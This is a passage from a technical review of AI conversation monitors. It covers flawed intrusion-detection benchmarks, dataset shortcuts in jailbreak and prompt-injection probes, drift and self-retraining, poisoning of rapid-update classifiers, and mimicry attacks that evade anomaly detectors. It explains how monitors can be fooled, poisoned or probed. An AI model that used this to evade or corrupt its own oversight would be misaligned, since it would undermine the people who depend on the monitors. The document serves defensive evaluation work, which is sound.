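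Anomaly detectors help most when an attack has an unusual form, as many jailbreaks do. In MOOD, adding two of these detectors raised jailbreak detection by 24 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations. However, the combined monitor also flagged almost every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language. Such a monitor is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking messages, and reviewers could read a small sample of what it flags.

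Neither approach reliably catches a new kind of harm when the conversation looks normal. In MOOD's insecure code test, a user asks for help with a routine programming task and the model supplies working code with a security hole. A monitor can recognise the harm only if it has learned what makes code insecure.

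## Why do test scores overstate how well a detector will work?

A test score predicts how well a detector will work in use only if the test data resemble the data it will be used on. For about a decade, much of the research on learned intrusion detectors relied on simulated traffic in which attacks differed from normal activity in ways that had nothing to do with attacking. Detectors could score well by picking up those differences. Tests of conversation monitors often have the same fault, because researchers tend to take harmful and harmless texts from different collections.

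### A simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the most comprehensive comparison of research intrusion detectors up to that time, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic contains private messages and sensitive details of break-ins, so the laboratory simulated both the normal traffic and the attacks. The simulated network represented an air force base with hundreds of workstations, but a single computer apparently generated all the base's background traffic in 1998.

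For the 1999 round, developers received three weeks of training data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* says that the first and third weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. The test used two more weeks of data, which contained 201 attacks. The laboratory ranked the systems by the share of attacks they detected with at most ten false alarms a day, counting only the attacks each system was designed to detect. The best four systems detected between 40% and 55% of these.

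McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory had published no evidence that its traffic would cause the same false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of what engineers call "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written programs, and some of it looks like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left it out. The simulated traffic was also very light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days he examined, whereas one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. A detector with a fixed false positive rate raises false alarms in proportion to the amount of traffic, so a limit of ten false alarms a day meant little without the traffic rate. Spreading the same packets over more days would have been enough to lower the daily count.

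### Detecting attacks from one byte

McHugh had shown only that nobody had validated the data. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the data was misleading, using a detector so simple that, in their words, it "could not possibly work". It read one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value not seen in training. They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and ran the detector again.

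| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected (of 177) | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the sender's address | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| First byte of the window size | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

With the first of these bytes, the detector would have competed with the best systems of 1999. The detector worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so a new address usually belonged to an attacker. But most public web servers regularly get new visitors, who usually account for the new addresses. The real server had visitors from 24,924 addresses, and 45% of those addresses appeared in only one session.

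The time to live is a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. It was one lower in hostile packets than in background traffic, probably because the laboratory generated the two on different machines. A detector that used this difference was identifying the machine that sent the packet, and a real attacker's packets would not differ in the same way.

Mahoney and Chan chose the promising bytes using the first two weeks of data and tested them on later weeks, so they did not tune the detector to the test. But the same simulation produced every week of data, so testing on later weeks could not expose a flaw that all the weeks shared.

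More sophisticated detectors had this problem too. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. Mahoney and Chan examined the reason for each detection and judged only 49 of the 87 legitimate, meaning that the detection relied on something plausibly connected with the attack. In the mixed traffic, they judged 25 of the 30 legitimate.

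### The KDD Cup data

The KDD Cup, a 1999 machine-learning competition, used a version of the 1998 data that described each connection by 41 features and a label. It became the most widely used data set for testing anomaly detectors. Researchers often reported detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms, yet few commercial products used these methods. In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues examined the data to find out why in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*.

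They found that 78% of the 4.9 million training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. About 80% of the training records were attacks, which are rare in real traffic. They trained seven standard learning methods three times each on small random samples. All 21 classifiers agreed on the correct label for 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. Many researchers had used random parts of the training set as their test set, so even a very simple method would have scored about 98%. Duplicates could also lower a score. One method reached only 65% on the test set, largely because it misjudged a single record that occurred many times.

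Tavallaee and colleagues thought the artefacts Mahoney and Chan had found did not affect the KDD data, since none of the 41 features recorded them. They removed the duplicates, kept a larger share of the difficult records and published the result as NSL-KDD. They admitted that the new dataset still had some of the problems McHugh had described and might not represent real networks.

### Why researchers kept using flawed data

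Tavallaee and colleagues recommended NSL-KDD anyway because public alternatives were lacking. Mahoney and Chan had given a similar reason in 2003 for repairing the DARPA data rather than abandoning them. Public collections of real traffic existed, but their publishers had removed the packet contents, which might include private emails and passwords. Many detectors need those contents. Researchers also wanted shared data to compare and reproduce results, which is impossible when each group tests on its own private traffic.

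The criticism changed practice slowly. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) noted that the DARPA data remained in wide use although people knew about the artefacts. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp) pointed out that published findings on the KDD data conflicted. The problem outlived these data sets, and *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) still describes network detectors as trained on large, flawed ones.

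Even researchers who have real traffic need to know which parts of it are attacks. Mahoney and Chan presumed that their university traffic was free of attacks when they mixed it in, but a manual search found 33 suspicious web requests. A simulation provides known labels but introduces artefacts. Researchers who study conversation monitors face a similar choice. Real conversations are private and their labels are uncertain, so researchers outside the AI companies often combine a public collection of attacks with a separate collection of harmless prompts.

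### Recurring errors

Flawed data are only one cause of inflated scores. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) identified ten common pitfalls, looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences, and found at least three in every paper.

Several of the pitfalls leak information from the test set into the detector. Researchers fit word weights or embeddings on the whole collection before splitting it, train on samples that are newer than the test samples, or choose the alarm threshold that works best on the test data. Other pitfalls make the test too easy. For example, if researchers drop test cases whose labels are uncertain, they never test the detector on the hard ones. For a conversation monitor, those would include the novelist's questions about poison.

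Arp and colleagues use the term "spurious correlations" for differences like the one in time to live. In their example, most attacks in a data set come from one part of the internet, and the detector learns to recognize that range of addresses instead of the attacks. They found this pitfall in 20% of the papers. It may be more common than that, because researchers often don't examine what their models have learned.

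### Holding out a whole dataset

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers shuffle their texts and divide them into, say, five equal parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. No text is in both the training and test data in the same round, but texts from the same source end up in both.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has six datasets of 100 texts each and a detector that gives every new text the label of the most similar training text. In ordinary cross-validation, the detector trains on 480 of the 600 texts, including about 80 from each dataset. The most similar text nearly always comes from the same dataset and so has the right label, which makes accuracy close to 100%.

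In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a detector on five of the six datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once.

| Dataset held out | Correct label | Most similar texts left in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | Harmful | "Ignore your rules" jailbreaks | 100% |
| "Ignore your rules" jailbreaks | Harmful | Role-play jailbreaks | 100% |
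| Trivia questions | Harmless | Homework questions | 100% |
| Homework questions | Harmless | Trivia questions | 100% |
| Emails with hidden instructions | Harmful | Office emails | 0% |
| Office emails | Harmless | Emails with hidden instructions | 0% |

Accuracy falls to 67%. The detector could tell the two kinds of email apart only while it had examples from both collections, perhaps by their signatures or layout, and it never learned to recognise a hidden instruction.

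In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on detectors of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, using 105,000 samples from 18 datasets. The main detector was a linear activation probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. On three other models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The effect varied widely between datasets.

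| Dataset | Accuracy with training texts from the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe's false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A likely reason is that most of the emails left in the training data came from two collections of prompt injections, much as in the invented example.

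Part of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it, by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But a provider would have a similar problem, because it has to choose a threshold before it knows what new traffic will look like. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

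### Shortcuts and failed repairs

Six of the 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so in those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. The dataset is easy to identify, since a classifier trained to name a text's source was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. Texts from the same dataset were also more similar in an ordinary text embedding, with an average similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for texts from different datasets. Embedding-based monitors can probably use the same shortcut, although Fomin tested mainly activation probes.

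To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once and each ideally standing for one concept. If *w* is a feature's weight in a classifier trained on everything, and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, the feature's retention is

*r* = the smallest value of *w*₍₋ᵢ₎/*w*, over all datasets *i*.

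A feature with a retention of 0.03 loses 97% of its weight when one particular dataset is missing, so its apparent value came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin counted any feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on the larger Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Removing the shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points because other features took their place, so Fomin does not claim that these particular features cause the gap.

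Fomin also tried seven standard repairs, and the best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points. Some gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the kinds of attack, but reweighting cannot supply missing examples, such as harmless emails in the style of the attack emails. Other repairs were meant to remove the information that identifies the dataset. One deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset. This improved accuracy by 21 points on one set of injections but cut it by 34 points on another, and overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points.

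These methods assume that a text's source and its harmfulness are separate pieces of information. The two partly overlapped in Fomin's probe, where 9.2% of the length of the weight vector lay in the directions that identified datasets, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Some overlap is unavoidable if every dataset has only one label, because removing all information about the source would also remove all information about harm. A remedy would then require new data that include both harmful and harmless texts of each kind.

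### Safe texts from one source, harmful texts from another

Many studies of conversation monitors use this design, so their scores are probably too high. This is only an inference for any study that has not tested its monitor on unseen sources. The size of the error will vary, as it did in Fomin's results.

A detector that learns only from safe texts, such as T3, cannot learn a shortcut from harmful ones. But it can still score well by recognising the source of a prompt if the harmless test prompts come from collections it has learned from. Testing it on harmless prompts from a new source would show whether it does. Its score could be much lower on such a test, since MTK raised far more false alarms on real users' prompts than on a curated collection.

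Tests can also understate how well a monitor will work. A provider can train on its own harmless traffic, so a test that keeps all such traffic out of training would make the monitor look worse than it is. Some features specific to a source also remain useful after deployment. If attackers keep copying a jailbreak template from the same website, the monitor can catch them by recognising the template.

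### A sound test

A developer should divide the data by source before fitting embeddings, choosing features or setting thresholds. The held-out sources should include harmless ones, because otherwise the developer cannot detect a rise in false alarms like the one on the Enron emails. The developer should also hold out closely related sources together. When Fomin held out two collections of harmful requests one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of the requests, but it caught only 44.6% when both collections were missing from the training data.

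The test data should also be newer than the training data. They need to come from real use, since later weeks of the same simulation did not help with the DARPA data.

Harmless test conversations should come from the service itself. The developer will usually have to add attacks to them, as Mahoney and Chan did with their server traffic, and the added texts may differ from real ones in length, language or formatting. The developer can also add harmless texts in the same way. If the monitor flags those too, it is reacting to how the texts were added.

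Detectors should be compared at the same low false positive rate, with thresholds set on separate data. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard. When the probe's threshold was raised to match Prompt Guard's false positive rate, it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. Results also need to be broken down by source, because an average can hide a very high false positive rate on one of them. One set of instructions for a language-model judge had a false positive rate of 18.9% overall but 91.1% on one collection of harmless emails.

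Finally, somebody should read the false alarms and a sample of the correct ones. Some false alarms will be real attacks with the wrong label, like the suspicious requests in the university's traffic, and some correct alarms will have an irrelevant cause, like the time to live. After the 1999 evaluation, the organisers asked developers to explain their systems' errors. Many of the missed attacks were easy to fix because the developers had deliberately left out some signatures and protocols. The false alarms were harder to fix because normal traffic naturally varies and overlaps with attacks. McHugh thought this exercise was probably much more useful than the scores for improving the systems.

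## How fast does a detector go out of date, and can it safely retrain itself?

A sound test shows how well a detector works on traffic from one period, but traffic keeps changing. Normal use changes when a provider launches a feature or gains users in another country, which mainly causes false alarms. Attacks also change as people find new jailbreaks and abandon old ones, which mainly causes misses. Both kinds of change are called drift. A monitor can also fail even if users' behavior stays the same, if the provider replaces the chat model whose activations a probe uses or the encoder (the model that computes the embeddings).

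### How quickly security tools went stale

Signatures become outdated as attackers find new methods, which had happened to Snort's old rules in Holm's test. Learned detectors also lose accuracy, but the loss is harder to see. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of malware classifiers, found that ordinary cross-validation hides it, partly because malware of the same family looks alike. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

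How quickly a detector goes out of date varies. According to *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of the machine-generated domain names that some malware uses get much worse within a year or two. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) followed a malware classifier month by month after three months of training. The threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. The classifier's AUC showed little of this, never falling below 0.9986. Another detector, tested on a different collection of files, barely changed in four months.

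### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaks changed, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts from February to December 2023. They collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and confirmed them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 using 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a different harmful request to each.

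They trained a detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then tried self-training, in which a detector learns from its own decisions:

1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. For a week, the detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
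3. The developer adds these prompts to the training data and treats the labels as correct.
4. The developer trains a new detector on all the data so far, and it labels the next week's prompts.

Self-training works if attacks change gradually. The detector still correctly labels a jailbreak slightly different from last month's, and training on it helps the detector recognise the next variation. Weekly self-training cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as good a result as weekly retraining on human labels.

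It was less reliable under other conditions. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, with weekly retraining.

| Detector and initial labelled data | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Full model, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Smaller model, one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
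| Small classifier on a frozen model, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last row is the closest to an embedding-based monitor. This classifier did best of all when retrained on true labels, so the frozen model's numbers still contained the information it needed. Retraining on its own labels made it slightly worse. Most of these experiments were run only once, so differences of less than a point may be chance. *JailbreaksOverTime* also tested retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, no better than never retraining.

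Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. The slow drift may also come partly from the simulation. It makes 3,000 draws from 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average and will usually recur after the detector has been trained on it. The data are also three years old and cover only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many different requests. A detector could go out of date much faster against today's attackers.

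Retraining a detector on its own labels is also riskier when jailbreaks are rare. Jailbreaks made up 17% of the dataset, so at 99.7% detection and 0.1% false positives, more than 99% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be correct. At the same rates, only about 9% would be correct at the invented chat service, and about 10,000 harmless conversations would be added to the training data as attacks every day. The provider would need a much stricter threshold for training labels than for alarms, or an independent check of the labels.

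### Testing what a suspect prompt does

Self-training is unreliable for a completely new kind of jailbreak, because the detector may label it harmless and then learn from that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect. If a moderation tool flags the chat model's reply as harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten known-harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to another model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

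The variety of questions helps rule out other explanations. If the original prompt was a harmful request that the model happened to answer, the model will usually refuse the new questions. If it was a long story written for one purpose, the model tends to continue the story and produce the same type of harm each time.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. On two kinds of computer-generated attack missing from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring works only after the reply is finished, and its false positive rate is high for automatic retraining, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts.

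### Updating after each unusual prompt

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates a guard model whenever it receives an unusual prompt. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's activations to the average activations of safe and of unsafe training prompts. If both distances are large, it treats the prompt as a new jailbreak and trains on it, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

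The researchers also checked whether the updates damaged performance on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score was 85%, compared with 80% for a version that retrained all its parameters. But if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, a model that flagged every prompt would score 80.3%, so the fully retrained version may have been flagging almost everything. Even a score of 85% could involve many false alarms, since a model could get it by catching 85% of the unsafe prompts and flagging 31% of the safe ones.

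The updates used only real jailbreaks. In deployment, unusual but harmless inputs would also trigger updates, and the model would learn to block them. One of the ten attacks translated harmful requests into Zulu, and the test included no harmless Zulu. A model could therefore score perfectly by treating all Zulu as dangerous, much as Akhi's classifier did with encoded text.

A more cautious system uses unusual traffic to warn that the detector needs attention. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the distribution of a classifier's latest scores with a fixed reference. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 messages after a change. The tests mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is a much larger change than a rise in harmful messages from 1 to 2 in 10,000. That rise would move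 no point on the cumulative distribution by more than 0.0001, so the alarm would miss it. The alarm is better suited to detecting changes in normal use, although on mixed production traffic it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until it was recalibrated. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) compares only incoming attacks and signals when they have changed enough to justify recalibration or adding a new source.

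### When the model or the encoder changes

An update to the chat model can ruin a probe's threshold without affecting how well the probe ranks prompts. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by one standard deviation of that curve, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless prompts. The AUC stays the same because the prompts are still in the same order.

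In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates, keeping each probe and its 1% threshold fixed. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. In the test where the false positive rate fell by more than half, the detection rate also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Eight of the ten tests where the false positive rate at least doubled came from a group in which most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, so routine updates may do less damage.

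Some updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computation, did so in at most 3.3%. Retrained probes recovered nearly all the loss, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe no longer extracted it correctly. Duan repaired every seriously affected probe by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which needs no labels. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false positive rate far from its target. Recalculating the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the rate within 4% of the target in all nine tests where they tried it.

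An embedding-based monitor avoids this problem as long as its encoder stays the same. If the encoder changes, the old vectors become useless, because independently trained models produce incompatible embeddings (*Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, 2026). If both encoders produce vectors of the same length, the software will still calculate similarities between old and new vectors, but the results will be meaningless. Depending on the detector, the provider has to recompute the similarity store, retrain the classifier, or re-estimate the anomaly detector's mean and covariance. It then has to set a new threshold, since a similarity of 0.8 may be rare with one encoder and common with another.

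Recomputing a store like the 13,811 jailbreaks of Alanova and colleagues is easy if the provider has kept the texts. For much larger collections, *Drift-Adapter* (2025) learns a function *g* that minimises the average of

‖*g*(*f*_new(*d*)) − *f*_old(*d*)‖²

over a sample of texts *d* embedded by both encoders. New messages can then go through *g* and be compared with the old vectors. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites search results 95% to 99% as good as with full recomputation, but concludes that reusing old vectors only postpones the work. Good search results also do not guarantee that an alarm threshold remains right.

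A monitor's confidence gives little warning of such failures. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to embeddings to simulate model updates. A classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. They say the noise rotated each embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for Gaussian noise implies about 31 degrees in 896 dimensions. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from this simulation.

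### Learning from traffic that attackers help to write

A detector that learns from live traffic learns partly from attackers, who can teach it to accept attacks or block harmless users. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), production safeguards, including some of Anthropic's, now update jailbreak classifiers through a rapid-update loop that attackers can contaminate.

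A detector that retrains on its own labels can also learn from its own mistakes, without any attacker. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning, and *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that the errors spread quickly when drift is severe. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that retrained this way, did worse than first reported once later researchers corrected for biases in the data, according to *ADAPT* (2025). *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping up with drift and resisting attackers are largely separate problems in malware detection.

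The first defence is to vet the training samples. People cannot label all the traffic, but they can check the attacks the detector is about to learn from and a random sample of the traffic it let through. *MORPH* (2024) combines self-training with human labels in this way to detect malware. The provider can also limit how many examples come from any one account or group of similar accounts. The harmless prompts used to set thresholds need the strictest protection. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 harmless ones and recalculated the threshold, the detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

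A second defence limits how far one update can move the boundary between harmful and harmless. For a linear classifier on embeddings of length one, changing the weights by Δ*w* and the constant by Δ*b* changes any message's score, before it is squeezed into a probability, by at most

‖Δ*w*‖ + |Δ*b*|.

If the provider caps this sum at 0.1, an update can't lower a message's probability from 0.5 to below 0.475. For a larger model, the provider can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts and reject the update if too many decisions change.

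Small changes can still add up: after 52 weekly updates under the same cap, the probability could have fallen from 0.5 to below 0.006. The provider therefore also needs a reference detector that is trained on vetted data and never updated. Reviewers should look at messages that the reference detector flags and the current version passes, since these may show that the current version has unlearned something. The reference detector will miss new attacks, so it cannot replace the current version.

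A secret set of labelled harmful prompts is another fixed point of comparison. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and used it to reduce detection of one category of harm, sometimes without disturbing the overall measures. A set of 47 to 99 prompts per category revealed all eight serious losses in detection. But they designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and nobody tried to evade it. It can also only reveal losses in the categories it covers.

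The provider needs to be able to roll back a bad update. To do this, it needs to save the encoder, stored vectors, classifier and threshold together, because an old threshold may not suit a new encoder. It also needs to record which examples entered each update. Piet and colleagues' detector retrains on everything it has collected, so if the provider restored an earlier version without removing the bad examples, the next retraining would bring the problem back.

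### When automatic retraining is justified

Automatic retraining is reasonable when drift is slow, the detector starts out accurate, most of its labels would be right at the real base rate, and its mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. A monitor that chooses conversations for later review might meet these conditions, but one that blocks help with weapons does not, because one bad update could let through the requests it should block.

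Other maintenance is safer to automate. After every model change, software can recalculate the threshold on vetted harmless prompts. This restores only the false positive rate, so the software can then measure detection on the secret harmful prompts. It can also add a vetted jailbreak to a similarity store, which affects only messages close to that jailbreak, whereas retraining a classifier can change its decision on any message. The software can train a new classifier and compare it with the frozen reference, but a person should decide whether to deploy it.

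## What can a monitor promise against attackers who imitate normal use?

Retraining helps a detector keep up with attacks that people have already used. It helps less against a mimicry attack, in which the attacker imitates what the detector accepts as normal. The attacker doesn't need to contaminate the training data or wait for the detector to go out of date.

### When accepted and harmful behaviour overlap

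Let *N* be the set of everything a detector accepts and *H* the set of everything that would cause the harm. If *N* and *H* do not overlap, the detector will catch every attack, including new ones. If they share even one member, an attacker who finds it can cause the harm without raising an alarm. A high detection rate on past attacks cannot rule out an overlap, because those attacks are only a sample of *H*, and most of the attackers were not trying to fool this detector.

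In an invented example, a detector monitors a program's actions. During training, the program opens a private file, reads it and displays it. It also opens a public file, reads it and sends it over the network. The detector stores every pair of consecutive actions from training and later flags any pair it has not stored. A stricter version does the same with sequences of three actions.

| Sequence of actions | Harmful? | Runs of two | Runs of three |
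|---|---|---|---|
| Open private file, read, display | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Open public file, read, send | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Open private file, read, send | Yes | Accepted | Flagged |
| Open public file, read, display | No | Accepted | Flagged |

With runs of two, the detector misses the theft because each pair of consecutive actions in it also appeared in training. Runs of three shrink *N* enough to exclude the theft, but they also exclude a harmless sequence that the program didn't perform during training. If the detector recorded only "open" and not which file was opened, the theft would look identical to the second row at any run length.

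Wagner and Soto (2002) popularized the term "mimicry attack" in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, developing an idea that Wagner and another colleague had sketched a year earlier. They studied pH, a detector that stores short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. After two days of training on a file-transfer server, pH detected a known attack. Wagner and Soto then used a search program and a few hours' work to find a similarly harmful version made up entirely of sequences pH had already stored, so no alarm threshold would have caught it.

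They never built this version into a working attack, and they tried only one attack on one program, so they were unsure how serious the threat would be in practice. They still concluded that designers had to defend against attackers who adapt, and advised them to monitor the arguments of system calls (such as the name of the file to open) and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

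### What richer features bought

*Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes a detector that examines the arguments of system calls. On 25 attacks in the 1999 DARPA data, it missed none and raised 39 false alarms, while a detector that looked for unfamiliar sequences of calls missed three and raised 208. The new detector raised fewer false alarms despite examining more detail, partly because it ignored the order of the calls. It also learned general properties of the arguments, such as their usual length and mix of characters, so a new file name did not necessarily raise an alarm. The DARPA data were artificial, but on the researchers' own mail server the detector raised 15 false alarms in about 496,000 calls.

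Mutz and colleagues argued that their detector would have caught Wagner and Soto's disguised attack. When they ran the original attack, the detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because of the arguments to a call that starts another program. Surrounding those calls with harmless ones would not have hidden them. However, Wagner and Soto's final version no longer used that call, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would have caught it. That version still had to write to the password file to add an account, which a detector that examines arguments might notice.

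Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, warned that a detector built to resist mimicry raises more false alarms until it has learned what is normal. It distinguishes more kinds of behaviour, so it needs more training to learn which are normal. Some researchers avoided this problem by deriving the permitted behaviour from the program's code. That nearly eliminates false alarms and prevents many mimicry attacks, but the detector accepts any attack that uses the program's existing code, such as a backdoor already built into it.

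Inoue and Somayaji recommended combining several simple detectors that observe different things. When either of two detectors can raise an alarm, an attack must lie in both *N*₁ and *N*₂ to escape. The combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two rates, so two detectors at 0.1% each flag at most 0.2% of harmless cases. Adding the second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first misses.

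### How long should the window be?

Early experiments found that a detector needed runs of at least six system calls to catch every test attack. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion traced this number to a single recording of an attack, in which the shortest unfamiliar run had six calls. Every shorter run in that recording had appeared in the training data, so a detector with a shorter window could not detect the attack. A different set of attacks would have produced a different number, so the right length cannot be worked out from normal data alone.

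False alarms on harmless behaviour missing from the training data quickly become a bigger problem as the window gets longer. With 50 kinds of action, there are 2,500 possible sequences of two actions and about 15.6 billion possible sequences of six. A program normally uses only a tiny fraction of them, but the training data have to cover that fraction. Tan and Maxion thought that an unnecessarily long window would only use more computing power, but their test could not show these false alarms because, apart from the anomalies they inserted, their artificial test data repeated one very common sequence.

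Wang, Parekh and Stolfo measured the trade-off on real web traffic in *Anagram*, using a detector that looks for unfamiliar runs of bytes. With the threshold set to catch every test attack, the detector flagged 0.021% of harmless packets when it used runs of three bytes, 0.006% with runs of five and 0.009% with runs of eight. Runs of three were too short to distinguish attacks from normal traffic, and longer runs needed more training, so an intermediate length worked best.

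### Can secrecy help?

Anagram's designers also tried to keep attackers from knowing exactly what the detector would examine. Each installation uses a secret random pattern to divide every packet into two parts, and scores each part separately. An attacker who surrounds an attack with normal material can't predict how the pattern will divide the two. Scoring the parts separately caused about as many false alarms on average as scoring whole packets, but the number varied more from one pattern to another.

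Randomisation protects the detector only while its pattern stays secret. *Randomized anagram revisited* showed that someone who can send the detector chosen inputs for a short time can recover the pattern, and that evasion is then easier than without randomisation. This is a serious problem for a chat provider, since any user can send messages and see which ones the provider blocks. The provider can slow such probing by acting on repeated alarms from an account and by changing the secret pattern regularly. It should still assume, as Wagner and Soto did, that attackers will learn how the detector works.

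Looking for a sufficiently anomalous attack hidden within apparently normal behaviour may work better than blind randomisation. *Masquerade mimicry attack detection* tested an algorithm that does this, and it detected attacks considerably better. This approach also has limits, because an attacker can spread an attack very thinly. Wang and colleagues estimated that Anagram would have to flag 10% to 25% of all packets to catch the most extreme cases. They proposed sending those packets to a slower, closely watched server that would still answer them, so that a false alarm would cause only a delay.

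### Why embeddings leave an overlap

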